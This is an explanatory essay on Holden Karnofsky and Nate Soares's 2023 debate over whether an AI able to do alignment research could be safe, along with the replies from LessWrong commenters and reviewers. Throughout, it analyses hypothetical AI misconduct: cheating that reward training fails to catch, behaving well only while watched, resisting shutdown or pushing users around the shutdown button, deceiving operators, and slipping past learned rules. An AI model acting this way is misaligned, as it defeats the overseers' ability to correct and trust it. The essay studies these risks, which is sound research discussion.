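# Holden Karnofsky's 2023 discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty

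## What did Karnofsky and Soares discuss, and where did they agree?

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence systems that do what their makers intend, even once the systems are too capable for people to check everything they do. This is difficult partly because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behavior as rules. During training, the system produces an output, an automatic procedure scores it, and small adjustments to the system make high-scoring behavior more likely. Good scores show how the system behaves in training, but they are weaker evidence of what it will do in untested situations. Some researchers fear that a very capable system that learned the wrong behavior could take control away from people altogether.

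Many people hope to hand much of the alignment work to AI systems. In the months before March 2023, Holden Karnofsky and Nate Soares debated whether an AI could be good enough at research to help with alignment and still be safe to use. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023), published on March 13, describes where their debate stood.

Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he co-founded. A profile from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Holden Karnofsky*, ranks it among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015. Five days before the post appeared, he began a leave of absence to try working on AI safety directly. His first reason, according to his announcement, *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety* (2023), was that transformative AI might arrive within the decade. He did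 not put the odds above 50%, but they were too high for his comfort. He never returned as co-chief executive; Open Philanthropy made him Director of AI Strategy that summer, and he now works at the AI developer Anthropic on its safety policy.

Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that has worked on alignment since long before the subject was popular. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky is probably the best-known pessimist about advanced AI, and Soares has a similar outlook.

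### How the post came about

In late 2022, Soares read drafts of a series on AI risk that Karnofsky was writing for his blog, Cold Takes, and told him that it left out one of the key difficulties of alignment. Karnofsky wanted to know what the difficulty was, and the two argued at length on Slack and in comments on shared documents. Karnofsky then drafted a summary, which they revised until both were reasonably happy with its account of the difficulty and of their disagreement. Karnofsky writes in a note that the revising probably took longer than the arguing, which he thought was appropriate because misunderstandings often come to light when someone tries to state a view briefly. Soares reviewed the final text in full.

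Karnofsky wrote up both positions and labeled nearly everywhere whose views he was describing. The two sections on how danger might arise each open with a warning that they describe Soares's views and that Karnofsky partly disagrees. Beside each warning, Soares comments "I broadly endorse this", adding that he would not use the words in quite the same ways. Some paragraphs have their own labels, such as "Holden and Nate agree on this paragraph". Soares's further remarks appear under his name in brackets and footnotes, and Karnofsky pasted in the Slack messages about where Soares's confidence came from. Most of Soares's argument is still in Karnofsky's words, though, and a "broad" endorsement leaves room for differences that neither of them spelled out.

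Karnofsky wrote that MIRI might later publish more detailed notes drawing on all of the Slack and document threads. In two places he left detail for those notes, on whether he should defer to Soares's judgment and on what AI-written research would count as evidence. MIRI does not seem to have published them. The closest is MIRI's *Truth and Advantage* (2023), which Soares released nine days after Karnofsky's post. It contains Soares's original comments on one Cold Takes draft, minimally edited, which set off the discussion and so predate it. A list of later posts that link to Karnofsky's summary, the latest from December 2025, includes nothing fuller, so the summary remains the main public record.

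The post was well received on LessWrong, the forum where much of the informal debate about alignment takes place. It drew 277 points and 43 comments, and a moderator curated it, or selected it for wider attention. The moderator found it "scary" that people in the field still had so many major disagreements they could not resolve, and praised the post's method more than either side's case. Karnofsky had seriously tried to state Soares's view as Soares would, had marked whose view was whose, and had looked for cruxes, meaning beliefs that would change a person's conclusion if they changed. The moderator wrote that the post was possibly the best public example of its kind.

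LessWrong users still thought highly of Karnofsky's post when they looked back at the posts of 2023. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* describes the yearly process, in which users nominate, review and vote on posts after a delay. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), users nominated 662 of the 6,264 posts written in 2023, and 408 people voted. Karnofsky's post came 39th, which put it among the 50 chosen for the site's "Best of LessWrong" collection. The ranking measures what one community found valuable and is only weak evidence of who was right. The one formal reviewer of the post judged that neither side had a "slam dunk case" but leaned toward taking Soares's worry seriously.

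### Two abbreviations

Most of the argument uses two abbreviations. The first, CIS, stands for convergent instrumental subgoals, which are aims that help with almost any larger goal. Karnofsky's examples are preserving one's options, gaining control of resources with many uses, and avoiding being turned off. These subgoals are "instrumental" because they are means to something else, and "convergent" because agents with very different ends would all have reason to adopt them. For example, an AI that aims to cure a disease and an AI that aims to win at chess both have reason to avoid being switched off, since neither could make much progress afterward.

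Small amounts of CIS are normal and not sinister, as when people save money or keep their options open. Karnofsky and Soares agreed that a human alignment researcher also has some CIS, and that a perfect imitation of one should be safe because such a person also has a very strong disposition against doing terrible things.

Karnofsky coined the term POUDA, "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions", for the terrible things an AI might do, such as designing and deploying a bioweapon. Avoiding POUDA is meant to be a low standard, which requires only that the AI refrain from the sort of thing that would make Karnofsky say "Whoa whoa". The AI does not need fully good values, and it does not need to pursue what humanity would want after ideal reflection (which alignment writers call coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV). It also does not need perfect corrigibility (accepting correction and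 shutdown from its operators) in situations so strange that the meaning of "shutdown" becomes unclear.

Although avoiding POUDA is a low bar, Karnofsky admits that he cannot define the term cleanly, because the same action may be fine in one setting and appalling in another. For example, whether making a chemical that is both poisonous and useful counts as POUDA depends on circumstances that he has no simple way to describe. He infers, in Soares's favor, that if no simple rule separates the good cases from the bad, an AI might learn to avoid POUDA in familiar situations but fail to avoid it in situations unlike those in its training ("out of distribution").

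### When an AI is dangerous

With these terms the two could agree on when an AI is dangerous. It has to meet three conditions together:

1. It is powerful, in that it could disempower humans if it aimed to.
2. It aims at CIS, perhaps only as a side effect of aiming at something else.
3. It does not reliably avoid POUDA.

Soares's comment on this part of the post was "Seems broadly right to me!"

Karnofsky uses "aim" to mean only that an AI acts as though it were trying to do something, so the definition does not depend on whether the system has desires. Soares used the word somewhat differently, but the post keeps to Karnofsky's usage. Some older arguments about AI risk relied on the AI maximizing a fairly simple utility function, which gives each possible state of the world a single score. The condition about CIS is weaker, because an AI with muddled and partly conflicting goals could fail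 to maximize anything and still go after resources and resist shutdown.

Most of the later dispute depends on what "reliably" means. Karnofsky defines it by the situations an AI will actually be in, so nobody has to prove that the AI would behave well in far-fetched hypotheticals. But those situations are likely to differ from training, and they may differ a lot for an AI working on unsolved scientific problems. Good behavior in testing therefore would not prove that the AI is reliable.

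An AI is dangerous in this sense only if it meets all three conditions. A weak system that seeks resources and has no scruples is a nuisance, but people can switch it off. A powerful system that seeks resources but can be trusted never to do anything monstrous is like an able, ambitious colleague. Karnofsky and Soares both wanted AI powerful enough to help, so they took power as given and focused on whether training would lead an AI to pick up CIS and, if so, whether it would also produce reliable POUDA-avoidance.

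### Why rewarding results teaches the wrong lesson

Karnofsky and Soares agreed that one way of building powerful AI would probably go badly. In this approach, developers use outcomes-based training, which means they reward an AI for its results regardless of how it achieved them. They ambitiously push AI systems toward more and more creative feats that humans could not perform themselves.

Such training would push strongly toward CIS. Gaining resources, keeping options open and removing obstacles help with nearly all hard, open-ended tasks, so training that rewards only results would repeatedly reinforce these habits.

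Meanwhile, the AI would learn a distorted lesson about bad behavior. Suppose developers reward an AI for making a website load faster, and it finds that it can falsify the loading times instead. If the overseers notice, they penalize it. If they don't, the trick earns at least as much reward as honest work. The AI might learn never to cheat, or it might learn never to cheat where the overseers would see it and could respond. When the overseers catch everything, both habits earn the same score, so training wouldn't favor the honest one. When they miss something, the second habit scores higher. Karnofsky thinks the AI would probably learn a "bastardized" version of POUDA-avoidance, avoiding what looks like POUDA to its overseers in situations where they can punish it.

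While the AI is weak, this looks like good behavior, because the overseers can catch and stop it. Once the AI is powerful, they may lose that ability, which its good behavior depended on. It would then be a powerful system that aims at CIS and does not reliably avoid terrible actions, which meets all three conditions for danger.

The post offers no experiment to support this argument about incentives, and none was needed because Karnofsky and Soares both already accepted the reasoning. The argument's strength depends partly on how much the overseers miss. Better monitoring would reduce how often training rewards concealment, but it would not by itself teach the AI why the action was wrong, and it gives no assurance about what happens if monitoring later fails. Karnofsky's limited optimism therefore rested on other ways of training, not on ordinary reward for results.

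### Where they parted

Karnofsky thought there might be ways to train an AI powerful enough to help a great deal, without a stage at which it aimed at CIS but did not yet reliably avoid POUDA. He also thought some of these were realistic options that people were actively considering and might carry out. The help he had in mind was needle-moving research, above all on alignment. Both men took this to mean research with many new insights, able to challenge the field's existing paradigms and move on to new ones. A tool like Copilot, which suggests lines of code to programmers, would not qualify.

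Soares saw a deep tension here, because he thought an AI would develop CIS on the way to doing research of that quality, well before it learned to avoid POUDA dependably. The dispute is therefore largely about which comes first. If the AI learns to avoid POUDA dependably before CIS grows strong, or at about the same time, developers get a useful system without first passing through a dangerous one. If CIS comes first, the AI is already a threat by the time it can do the research. To keep the question concrete, they discussed a thought experiment in which an AI learns to act exactly as one particular alignment researcher would. Karnofsky had picked this case as one well toward the safe end.

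Karnofsky put Soares's confidence on this point at around 85%. Karnofsky himself thought the danger was possible but much less likely, at least under some forms of training one can imagine. The gap is narrower than it might sound, since Soares did not call the tension impossible to resolve. He complained that most people were not seriously contending with it. He had made a similar complaint in an earlier essay, where he said he was pessimistic because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts of alignment. He called it "flatly false" that his pessimism came from alignment being extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level.

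Karnofsky guessed that this was one of his two biggest disagreements with Soares and Yudkowsky. The other concerns the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly begin to carry over to fields far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but its good behavior does not. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored appetites for food and sex because they led our ancestors to leave descendants, but when humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they kept the appetites and invented condoms. Soares expects many kinds of training to lead to the same general skills of accurate and useful thinking, and sees nothing comparable that would draw an AI's goals toward ours. Karnofsky questioned how likely such a turn is to open a massive gap in ability between AI systems and the people supervising them. He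 too expected progress to be "explosively fast" by any normal standard, but not quite as sudden as he thought Soares and Yudkowsky expected.

The dispute about research does not depend on such a leap. An AI could improve slowly, with supervisors roughly keeping pace, and still acquire the habits that make it useful before the ones that make it safe.

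## Why did Soares expect a research-capable AI to be dangerous?

Soares and Karnofsky examined Soares's case through a thought experiment that starts from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 learned mainly by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Karnofsky proposed a model with about 1,000 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and as much extra data and computing power as a network of that size could use well.

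Karnofsky and Soares assumed that during this first phase, called pretraining, the model would become able to stand in for the best alignment researchers of the day and "solve alignment" mostly by itself. For example, it might do interpretability research, which studies what the parts of a neural network do, on a vast scale. Eventually it might understand its own workings well enough to give people a version of itself that would be much easier to make safe.

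Pretraining would give the model this ability but wouldn't direct it to the job. Developers would therefore add a little reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's behavior and adjust the model toward higher scores. Karnofsky suggested about ten episodes, all training the model to act exactly as one particular alignment researcher would, whom the post calls Alice. The imitation would have to stay accurate out of distribution, because a model that could only repeat research already in its data wouldn't help.

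Karnofsky did not mean the setup to be realistic. One commenter asked why developers would use reinforcement learning when they could train the model directly on examples of a researcher's work, and why real developers do so much further training if ten episodes are enough. These are fair engineering questions, but they mostly don't affect the argument, because Karnofsky and Soares took the model's ability for granted and asked only whether it would be dangerous, in the sense they had already agreed on.

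### Why Karnofsky chose an easy case

The setup looks safe because the model imitates Alice, and both men expected a perfect copy of her to be harmless. Karnofsky also had two reasons of his own. The developers do not reward superhuman feats, so they give the model no extra push toward CIS. They also do so little reward-based training that they have few chances to reward bad behavior by mistake.

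Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who mostly sided with Karnofsky here, also thought imitation of humans was the main reason to expect the AI in the thought experiment to be safe. He wrote in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023) that a model trained almost entirely on human text would make only plans whose means and ends were both typical of humans, which would exclude a coup against humanity. But he was highly skeptical that anyone could reach transformative AI that way. If he is right, the thought experiment offers reassurance only about systems that won't become transformative.

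Karnofsky said in advance that if this procedure had at least a 20% chance of producing safe, powerful AI, he would conclude that many other, more realistic procedures with similar properties had a chance too. In that case, the first powerful systems might be safe by luck, and extra effort could improve the odds. If the chance was 10% or less, he would stop counting on luck. People would then need major progress in interpretability, systems of checks and balances, fundamentally better ways of training, or something else. He did not say what he would conclude if the chance was between 10% and 20%.

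### The two premises

Soares thought that even this procedure would probably end badly. Karnofsky breaks the argument into two premises and believes that both have to be true for the danger to arise:

1. Needle-moving research runs through CIS. An AI has to pick up a significant amount of CIS before it can do such research.
2. Robust POUDA-avoidance takes much more training to learn than a dangerous amount of CIS does. "Robust" here means that it works as intended in situations at least as novel as the ones such research involves.

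If both premises hold, CIS comes first, and the dangerous phase of training is long. Karnofsky and Soares agreed that it is "super not clear" how to repair the resulting system. They also agreed that the situation would be very bad if many developers were racing to train AI this way, because the most careful might hold back but others would not do so for long.

The post mentions a stronger version of the premise about POUDA-avoidance, but only in parentheses. In this version, the training an AI needs to acquire CIS is part of the training it needs to learn POUDA-avoidance, so it would have to learn quite a lot of CIS first. More training might eventually make the AI safe, but it would be dangerous before then. The post gives no separate argument for this version, although it matters a great deal to whether an AI would learn CIS or POUDA-avoidance first.

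### What happens when Alice's plan runs out

To show how the danger might arise, Karnofsky describes the AI as a collection of "mini-AIs", small components that each match or promote one pattern. Training gives more weight to the components that push in successful directions. He offers this as a rough sketch because nobody could give a real mechanical account of such a system.

Suppose Alice studies neural networks by working out what their individual neurons do. Early in training, the model is bad at predicting her and improves by learning shallow facts, such as that her favorite color is blue and that when she finishes with one neuron she starts on another. Even a model that had learned only patterns like these might analyze 1,000 neurons in much the way that a team at Anthropic had analyzed ten.

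The shallow patterns eventually stop helping. Alice has now decoded every neuron in a network and has to think about how they fit together, which nobody has done before. Her written plan might include the step "now think of new insights", but that gives almost no guidance. According to Soares, the model's development can then go one of two ways.

The model may succeed by strengthening components that carry out general goal-pursuing steps, such as getting a full picture of the problem, gaining knowledge and options that would help with almost any goal, and finding and removing obstacles. These components help it predict Alice because she is doing the same things. The model would have learned them from all kinds of people and situations, so they would not be specific to Alice or to research. Otherwise, it fails by what the post calls "ambling around", which makes it harmless but useless. It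 produces steps that resemble Alice's only on the surface, such as decoding the first neuron again, picking a neuron from an unrelated network, or writing at length about what she has done without getting closer to the next important step.

The post argues well that shallow patterns will eventually be insufficient, since by assumption the model has reached a situation with no close precedent. But it only asserts that nothing except broad CIS can replace them. A large collection of narrower research skills might be enough, and Karnofsky's doubts are partly about this. Soares later argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that long, difficult projects require an agent to get around surprises and obstacles and then turn back toward the same outcome. He called the point "almost tautological" and the post vague. One commenter was inclined to accept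 it for planning but was less sure that it held for design work, which involves fewer surprises. Much alignment research is arguably closer to design than to planning.

Predicting Alice also need not make a model dangerous, because it could represent her pursuit of goals as a fact about her, as a novelist does with a character, without pursuing anything outside the imitation. Soares thought that the components would keep operating once the model left training and began pushing the research frontier, and that they would lead it to adopt strange goals and remove whatever stood in the way. He added in a note that developers could not just switch the components off, because the AI needs them to make any progress beyond its training. If so, the problem would be hard to fix, but it wouldn't follow that imitating an ambitious person makes a system ambitious itself.

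### Why POUDA-avoidance might not keep up

Predicting Alice also teaches the model something about her values. If she could murder someone undetected and gain more resources for alignment research by doing so, the model should predict that she wouldn't. Soares accepted that the model would get easy cases like this right. He was worried about "truly exotic" ones, such as when an AI has found a highly reliable way to conquer the world, or has gone through a long series of reflections with nothing to correct it if some of them went wrong.

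Karnofsky is cautious about why POUDA-avoidance would take so much more training. He writes "I'm not that sure how much there is to say" and calls the reasons he gives "potential contributors". He doesn't measure any of them, so the post doesn't establish how large the difference in training would be.

Training data may be part of the explanation. People constantly make plans, gather resources and get around obstacles, and the text a model learns from is full of examples. These habits also carry over easily from one setting to another. Soares thought the data would contain nothing comparable for POUDA-avoidance. This is plausible for exotic cases, because no one has written down what a decent person does after finding a reliable way to conquer the world. It is less convincing for ordinary ones. Human writing contains a great deal about what people find appalling, and one commenter proposed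 treating everything a language model has read as training in POUDA-avoidance.

Good behavior is also poor evidence of good motives. If Alice secretly wanted to conquer the world and turn it into paperclips, she still would not murder strangers for their money, because that would be a bad way to get paperclips. A model that represented her as having this goal would predict her everyday actions about as well as one that represented her as kind, so training would have no error to correct. Training would correct a model that lacked CIS, because it would predict her badly whenever she did something resourceful.

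Soares argued in a note that the model need not picture Alice as a secret villain, whose constant chafing at society's rules would show in her recorded thoughts. It could take her to be somewhat inconsistent, do some philosophy slightly badly, and conclude that she is selfish at heart and would put a back door in the "aligned" AI if she could. He called this example "blatant and implausible" and meant it only to show the type of mistake. The reasoning establishes that ordinary behavior cannot rule out every bad motive, but not that training would favor a bad motive over the kind one, which fits the same evidence and is probably the more natural reading of most alignment researchers.

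Mistakes in POUDA-avoidance might also last longer than mistakes in CIS. The model will probably learn both imperfectly. When it pursues a goal badly in a new situation, it can notice that it is not gaining power or options and adjust. When its POUDA-avoidance is slightly off, the situation need not reveal the mistake. In a 2022 essay, Soares had considered an objection to this idea, voiced by an imaginary version of the researcher Vivek Hebbar. The objection was that if developers score an AI on what they value, every adjustment teaches it a little about being both capable and good, so the two should improve together. Soares replied that he expected many of an AI's gains to come from outside training, just as much of what humans can do is stored in their culture and textbooks rather than their genes. The objection still applies to whatever the AI learns while people are scoring it. Soares's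 reply depends on a forecast about how AI will develop, and the human analogy is only weak evidence for that forecast.

Other writers have argued that good behavior could generalize further than ability. In *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025), Byrnes summarizes the optimistic argument that an AI robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient can let that motive guide it in a wide variety of situations. Pessimists question whether the AI has such a motive, and Soares's points about data and hidden goals are mostly reasons to doubt that it does. The list in Karnofsky's post gives more of an argument for the general claim than Soares had given in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), where he predicted the sharp left turn but said he was "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it".

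### Reflection and the failed proof

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* singles out reflection because Soares thought that research required it and that it could also change an AI's goals. He used "reflection" to mean asking what one is really trying to do and why. A person who does this may reorganize a project, or may realize they never cared much about its purpose. Soares thought these two effects were hard to separate. He mainly had in mind the way researchers develop new concepts and start thinking in qualitatively new ways, rather than an AI rewriting its own code, though he suspected that real developers might let an AI experiment with its code as well.

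A commenter described spending several weeks trying to prove that a certain probability distribution must take a specific form, before becoming convinced that it did not. They then asked why they had wanted the result. Perhaps that form had useful properties, in which case a more general form might have slightly weaker versions of them. Researchers have to reconsider their goals like this, both within an hour's work and over years, because nobody can give them a correct route to the answer in advance.

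The same habit of asking why it wanted something, and how else to get it, could be dangerous when an AI applies it to something close to its main goal. In the commenter's example, people ask an AI to work out corrigibility, and it discovers that corrigibility as they first defined it is impossible, so it starts looking for alternatives. If its learned goal only roughly matches the one its developers intended, those alternatives are especially likely to lie where the two goals differ.

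Even so, the commenter gave Soares's argument much less weight than Soares did, because they disagreed about what slows research down. The commenter took Soares to believe that the main bottleneck is noticing that one's ideas are wrong and letting go of them. The commenter thought that competent researchers do this fairly quickly, and that the slow part is finding useful and correct pieces of a theory among an enormous number of possibilities. An AI could be very good at that search with only modest reflection. The commenter still considered Karnofsky's training procedure "pretty doomed", because it could fail in many other ways.

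Soares also expected reflection to change an AI's aims because it changes people's. Humans who reflect a lot sometimes end up doing crazy things, and he pointed out that societies capable of radically new reasoning tend to go through large cultural shifts. But these examples don't show how often reflection leads someone to give up basic decency, which is the kind of change that would matter here. Another commenter observed that few top scientists seem to have gone crazy in a POUDA-like way, or to have done an unusual amount of philosophy.

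### Keeping to the letter of a rule

The remaining reason is that POUDA-avoidance rules out some otherwise effective plans. It depends on what humans happen to value, while CIS reflects general facts about how to achieve almost anything. A capable AI would do better at nearly any goal if it got around these limits by finding an action that its learned rules technically allowed, or by changing itself so that the rules no longer applied. Soares saw this as a persistent pressure that grows as the AI gets better at finding ways around its rules.

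MIRI later made a similar argument about corrigibility in material accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints some of that material, including a small mathematical problem that MIRI researchers had worked on for years. Suppose the utility function U1 gives an AI high scores for following instructions, and U2 gives it high scores for shutting down cleanly. The AI should follow U1 until someone presses a button and U2 afterward. An AI that maximizes only U1 has reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, because shutting down would lower its expected U1 score.

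An obvious repair is to give the AI a combined function, V, which equals U1 if nobody has pressed the button and U2 if somebody has, but this gives the AI a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. If U2 is easier to score well on, the AI has reason to get the button pressed, for instance by frightening its users, and if U1 is easier, it has reason to keep them away from the button. The designers could rescale the two functions so that the AI expects the same score from each, but this works only until a setback lowers its expected score on U1, which again gives it reason to want the button pressed. MIRI put the problem to mathematicians at several workshops, and none of them found a good solution.

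This is the most precise support for the idea that restraint conflicts with pursuing goals, but it addresses a harder problem than the one Karnofsky and Soares discussed. The button problem concerns an AI that maximizes a utility function and must stay correctable in every situation. They were asking about an AI that may be muddled and only has to avoid egregious acts in the situations it actually meets.

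Soares's *Truth and Advantage*, the set of comments that started the discussion, explains the same pressure in terms of deception, without mathematics. An AI could often do better at its immediate task by deceiving its operators, and that is a fact about the world. Developers could try to make it untrue, but Soares thought this would be as hard as solving alignment in full. Otherwise, they have to keep the AI from noticing or using the fact.

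Soares compares keeping an AI from noticing with trying to train one never to learn that the Earth is round. While the AI is weak, training it on the writings of flat-earthers may be enough. As it improves, it learns some trigonometry, reads about shadows in Alexandria and Syene, and has a map showing both cities. From these it can work out that the Earth is round and how large it is, as Eratosthenes did in antiquity. Developers cannot remove trigonometry without ruining the AI's usefulness. They also cannot count on catching the belief early, because the steps leading to it are harmless pieces of geometry and geography that the AI can combine all at once.

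Developers might let the AI know the truth and train it to be reluctant to act on it. Soares answers with the example of Paul Tibbets, who piloted the plane that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Tibbets's mother had probably taught him not to hurt people, and few humans could bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but he still dropped the bomb. Similarly, an AI might find a new way of looking at an action, so that its trained reluctance no longer applies but the benefit of the action remains.

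The round Earth example makes a strong case about knowledge, because facts support one another and an AI that is good at science will keep encountering them. But Soares also needs to claim that an AI that notices an advantage will take it, and he writes that he makes this claim "without much defense". People often see that a theft or a lie would benefit them and decide against it, even in unfamiliar situations. The story of Tibbets shows that such scruples can fail when the act looks different from the ones a person learned to avoid, but not that they usually fail, or that an AI's would fail more often than a person's.

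## Why did Karnofsky remain more hopeful?

Soares's argument needs both of its premises to be true, and Karnofsky doubted each one. In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, he lists two of his own beliefs that conflict with Soares's story and calls them possible cruxes.

One reason is that Karnofsky thought a realistic amount of training might be enough to make an AI robustly avoid "pretty obviously unintended/dangerous actions" (POUDA). He suspected that Soares thought it was harder than he did to teach an AI this low standard without also teaching it much grander values.

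The other reason is that alignment research might need only narrow abilities. Soares seemed to think that an effective AI researcher would necessarily reflect a great deal or attempt something hugely ambitious, such as disempowering all of humanity. Karnofsky pictured a system that is "dumb in many ways" and does not reflect in a way that greatly changes it, but still does alignment research of more or less any quality.

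Karnofsky thought the question about narrow abilities might matter more, because his answer to it affects his answer about training. If research required deep reflection, the AI would end up in situations very far from its training, and he would find robust POUDA-avoidance much less plausible. His hope that the AI will behave well therefore depends partly on his view of what research requires.

### Replies to the two beliefs

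Karnofsky thought the setup was safe partly because he expected a small amount of reinforcement learning to be enough. The post's formal reviewer on LessWrong wondered why he had expected this. The reviewer was writing after OpenAI's success with o1 and o3, which learned through heavy reinforcement learning to reason before answering.

The reviewer also complained that the post barely supports the belief about training, which is fair, since Karnofsky states it in a sentence and then only clarifies how low the bar is. The reviewer guessed his reasoning was that alignment researchers in the training data never build nanobots that take over the world, so an AI imitating one wouldn't either. But the reviewer would consider it right to build them in some situations, and a good enough imitation of the reviewer would do the same. Safety then depends on whether the AI correctly captures which situations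 those are. An imitation that never built the nanobots would be safe only because it imitated the reviewer inaccurately.

The reviewer also didn't accept that an accurate imitation of a human must be safe, since plenty of people would abuse unlimited power. Other readers raised a similar doubt when one of them proposed a simpler thought experiment, a human researcher whose mind runs 100 times faster. Karnofsky thought that he and Soares would both call this safe, but some readers disagreed because a person who reflected for that long might end up with very strange values. Karnofsky answered that the values of future generations will also drift, and that people usually expect misaligned AI to diverge from us far more drastically than our descendants would. This answer is reasonable for sped-up humans, but it doesn't address Soares's worry about a flawed copy of a human.

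Karnofsky's essay "Success without dignity", published the day after the discussion, gives better support for his belief. He suggested that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may already have the concept of doing what its supervisor hopes for, in the sense most people would mean. A little reinforcement learning could then be enough to point the model at that concept. The model could instead learn to fool its supervisor, but an AI of roughly human ability might struggle to do that under even basic audits, so training would seldom reward it. This at least explains how a model could learn POUDA-avoidance with little training. Karnofsky presented this account as plausible rather than likely, and it becomes less convincing as developers rely more on rewarding outcomes.

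On narrow abilities, the reviewer called the dispute mostly "a battle of intuitions" but leaned toward Soares. The reviewer argued that even purely mental work requires planning how to think about a problem, and that researchers have to examine their own methods. The reviewer added that working on alignment had led them to reflect a great deal on their own values. Given both beliefs, the reviewer argued, Karnofsky needs an imitation good enough to be useful but not good enough to be dangerous, and it is unclear whether one exists.

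That is a real difficulty for a plan that relies on copying a whole person, but it assumes that research skill and dangerous goal pursuit grow together as the copy improves, which Karnofsky denied. An AI could be excellent at designing experiments and poor at imitating Alice in other ways. Examining one's methods is also a much smaller step than revising one's ultimate goals, although Soares doubted that the two can be cleanly separated.

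### Could a collection of simple tricks do research?

One commenter thought that by the time of GPT-2, a weaker predecessor of GPT-3, language models should have been moving Soares toward the view that "big bags of heuristics" can do human-level intellectual work when combined. A heuristic is a simple rule or pattern that works often enough to be useful. On this view, a model can do such work without making long-term plans or hacking its computer to get more resources. The commenter added that ordinary training would be unlikely to teach a model to hack its hardware, because the procedure that calculates each adjustment to the model treats the computation as fixed and doesn't account for tampering.

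Another commenter replied on Soares's behalf that he would not have predicted that GPT-4 would hack its hardware, so its failure to do so is not evidence against his view. Soares distinguishes thinking that is both useful and dangerous from thinking that is neither, and he would not have expected GPT-4 to reach the first kind. GPT-2 avoided seeking power mainly by "not being very good at cognition". Soares also doubted that language models would do needle-moving research at all, and had accepted that assumption only to explore what would follow from it.

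The answer means that Soares did not make a failed prediction, but it also makes his view harder to test. If every harmless system counts as one that has not yet done the important kind of thinking, harmless work can't be evidence against his view unless it is needle-moving research. Even the commenter who defended him found the sharp division "a little weird".

A third reader suggested that AI systems could apply existing insights on a huge scale, for example by analyzing far more of a neural network than people could, and human researchers could use the results to form new insights. They could repeat this several times, with humans doing all the work that goes beyond the training data. This would avoid Soares's problem, but it would give up on Karnofsky's more ambitious hope that an AI could have the insights itself. Someone replied that most of the hard work is turning informal intuitions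 into good formal definitions, which would remain slow if only humans could do it.

### The imagined game behind Soares's confidence

Karnofsky asked why Soares was around 85% confident. Soares replied that his confidence came from playing both sides of an imagined game about how training might go wrong.

The attacker, who argues Soares's side, proposes a way the AI could depart from POUDA-avoidance once it is in use. The defender names a situation in the training data where an AI foolish enough to do that would already have been penalized. The attacker can then propose a subtler failure, or name something else the AI might have learned that would still lead to the failure, either something shallower than Alice's real values or something untrue of her. They go back and forth until one of them is stuck.

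The attacker wins if the defender has to rely on exotic and unlikely training data. The defender wins if the attacker has to assume that the AI learned unnatural concepts. The defender also wins if the remaining failures would come so late that people could first use the AI for a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to end the danger from AI more generally.

In "hard mode", the defender can use only data that people would plausibly produce without trying to prevent these problems. In "easy mode", the data can come from people who are trying to prevent them. If the defender could win only in easy mode, Soares said he would still be entitled to warn that everyone will die unless others also learn to spot such problems, because he can't find them all alone.

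Soares admitted that the moves are all invented and that players would struggle to agree on whose moves were less plausible. He thought he and Karnofsky each expected to win. He also counted it in his favor that people on the other side usually argued that nobody knows what would happen, rather than producing rounds that ended well.

One commenter tried playing alone:

- The attacker opened with an AI that kills researchers working on AI capabilities. The defender replied that the training data would be full of arguments against this.
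- The attacker supposed that the AI notices Alice accepts killing in war, and concludes after long reflection that murder can be acceptable too. The defender answered that the data also explains why people treat war and murder differently, and that training would heavily penalize a prediction of Alice writing a serial killer's manifesto.
- The attacker turned to deaths through inaction. Alice might let people die without feeling responsible, so the AI could set up a bureaucracy in which nobody feels responsible for the researchers' deaths. The defender imagined a biology company whose well-meaning employees collectively produce a bioweapon, and conceded that perhaps nothing in the data specifically rules it out. But it seemed a wild departure from Alice's usual work of interpreting neurons.

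The commenter could not tell whose point this ending supported. Reflection might have taken the AI far outside its training, as Soares feared, or the attacker might have won only by proposing something implausible. The exercise moved the commenter slightly toward Karnofsky's view, though they thought the attacker might have won with stronger players.

A game like this is useful for finding holes in a safety argument. But when the attacker finds a failure that no likely training data would prevent, this shows only that the failure is possible. To justify 85%, Soares also needs to know how often training would produce such an AI, which depends on the concepts that neural networks find natural. Players can only guess this, and someone who plays both sides will make the same guess for each. Another commenter defended Soares's method by comparing it to the thought experiments that physicists such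 as Einstein used to sharpen their intuitions. But physicists could later check their intuitions against measurements, and nobody had checked the results of Soares's game that way.

### Why Karnofsky did not defer

Karnofsky found it "not implausible" that someone who had thought about the subject in much more detail could be about 70% confident in Soares's view. His own estimate, in "Success without dignity", was a below 50% chance that human-level ability is hard to reach without ambitious, misaligned aims. He also doubted that most people were in a position to be 70% confident, or that they should trust that Soares or Yudkowsky was.

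Karnofsky did not trust Soares to have thought about the question as well as Soares believed he had, even though Soares had almost certainly spent more hours on it. Karnofsky also thought that creative intellectual work does not need the moves that Soares described. He had discussed related matters with several machine learning researchers, including "Paul", apparently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and thought that they understood Soares's intuition and rejected it. He called this "a huge judgment call" and said he would not be surprised to learn that they had misunderstood. A less important reason was that he thought Yudkowsky had been clearly wrong about some related questions about how intellectual work gets done.

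The appeal to Christiano is weak support for optimism in general. In November 2026, Christiano thought that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to the summary of Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He hoped that AI systems would work out a solution during a period of very fast AI progress. A person can reject Soares's particular argument and share Karnofsky's hope of using AI for alignment research, but still think the outcome is in serious doubt.

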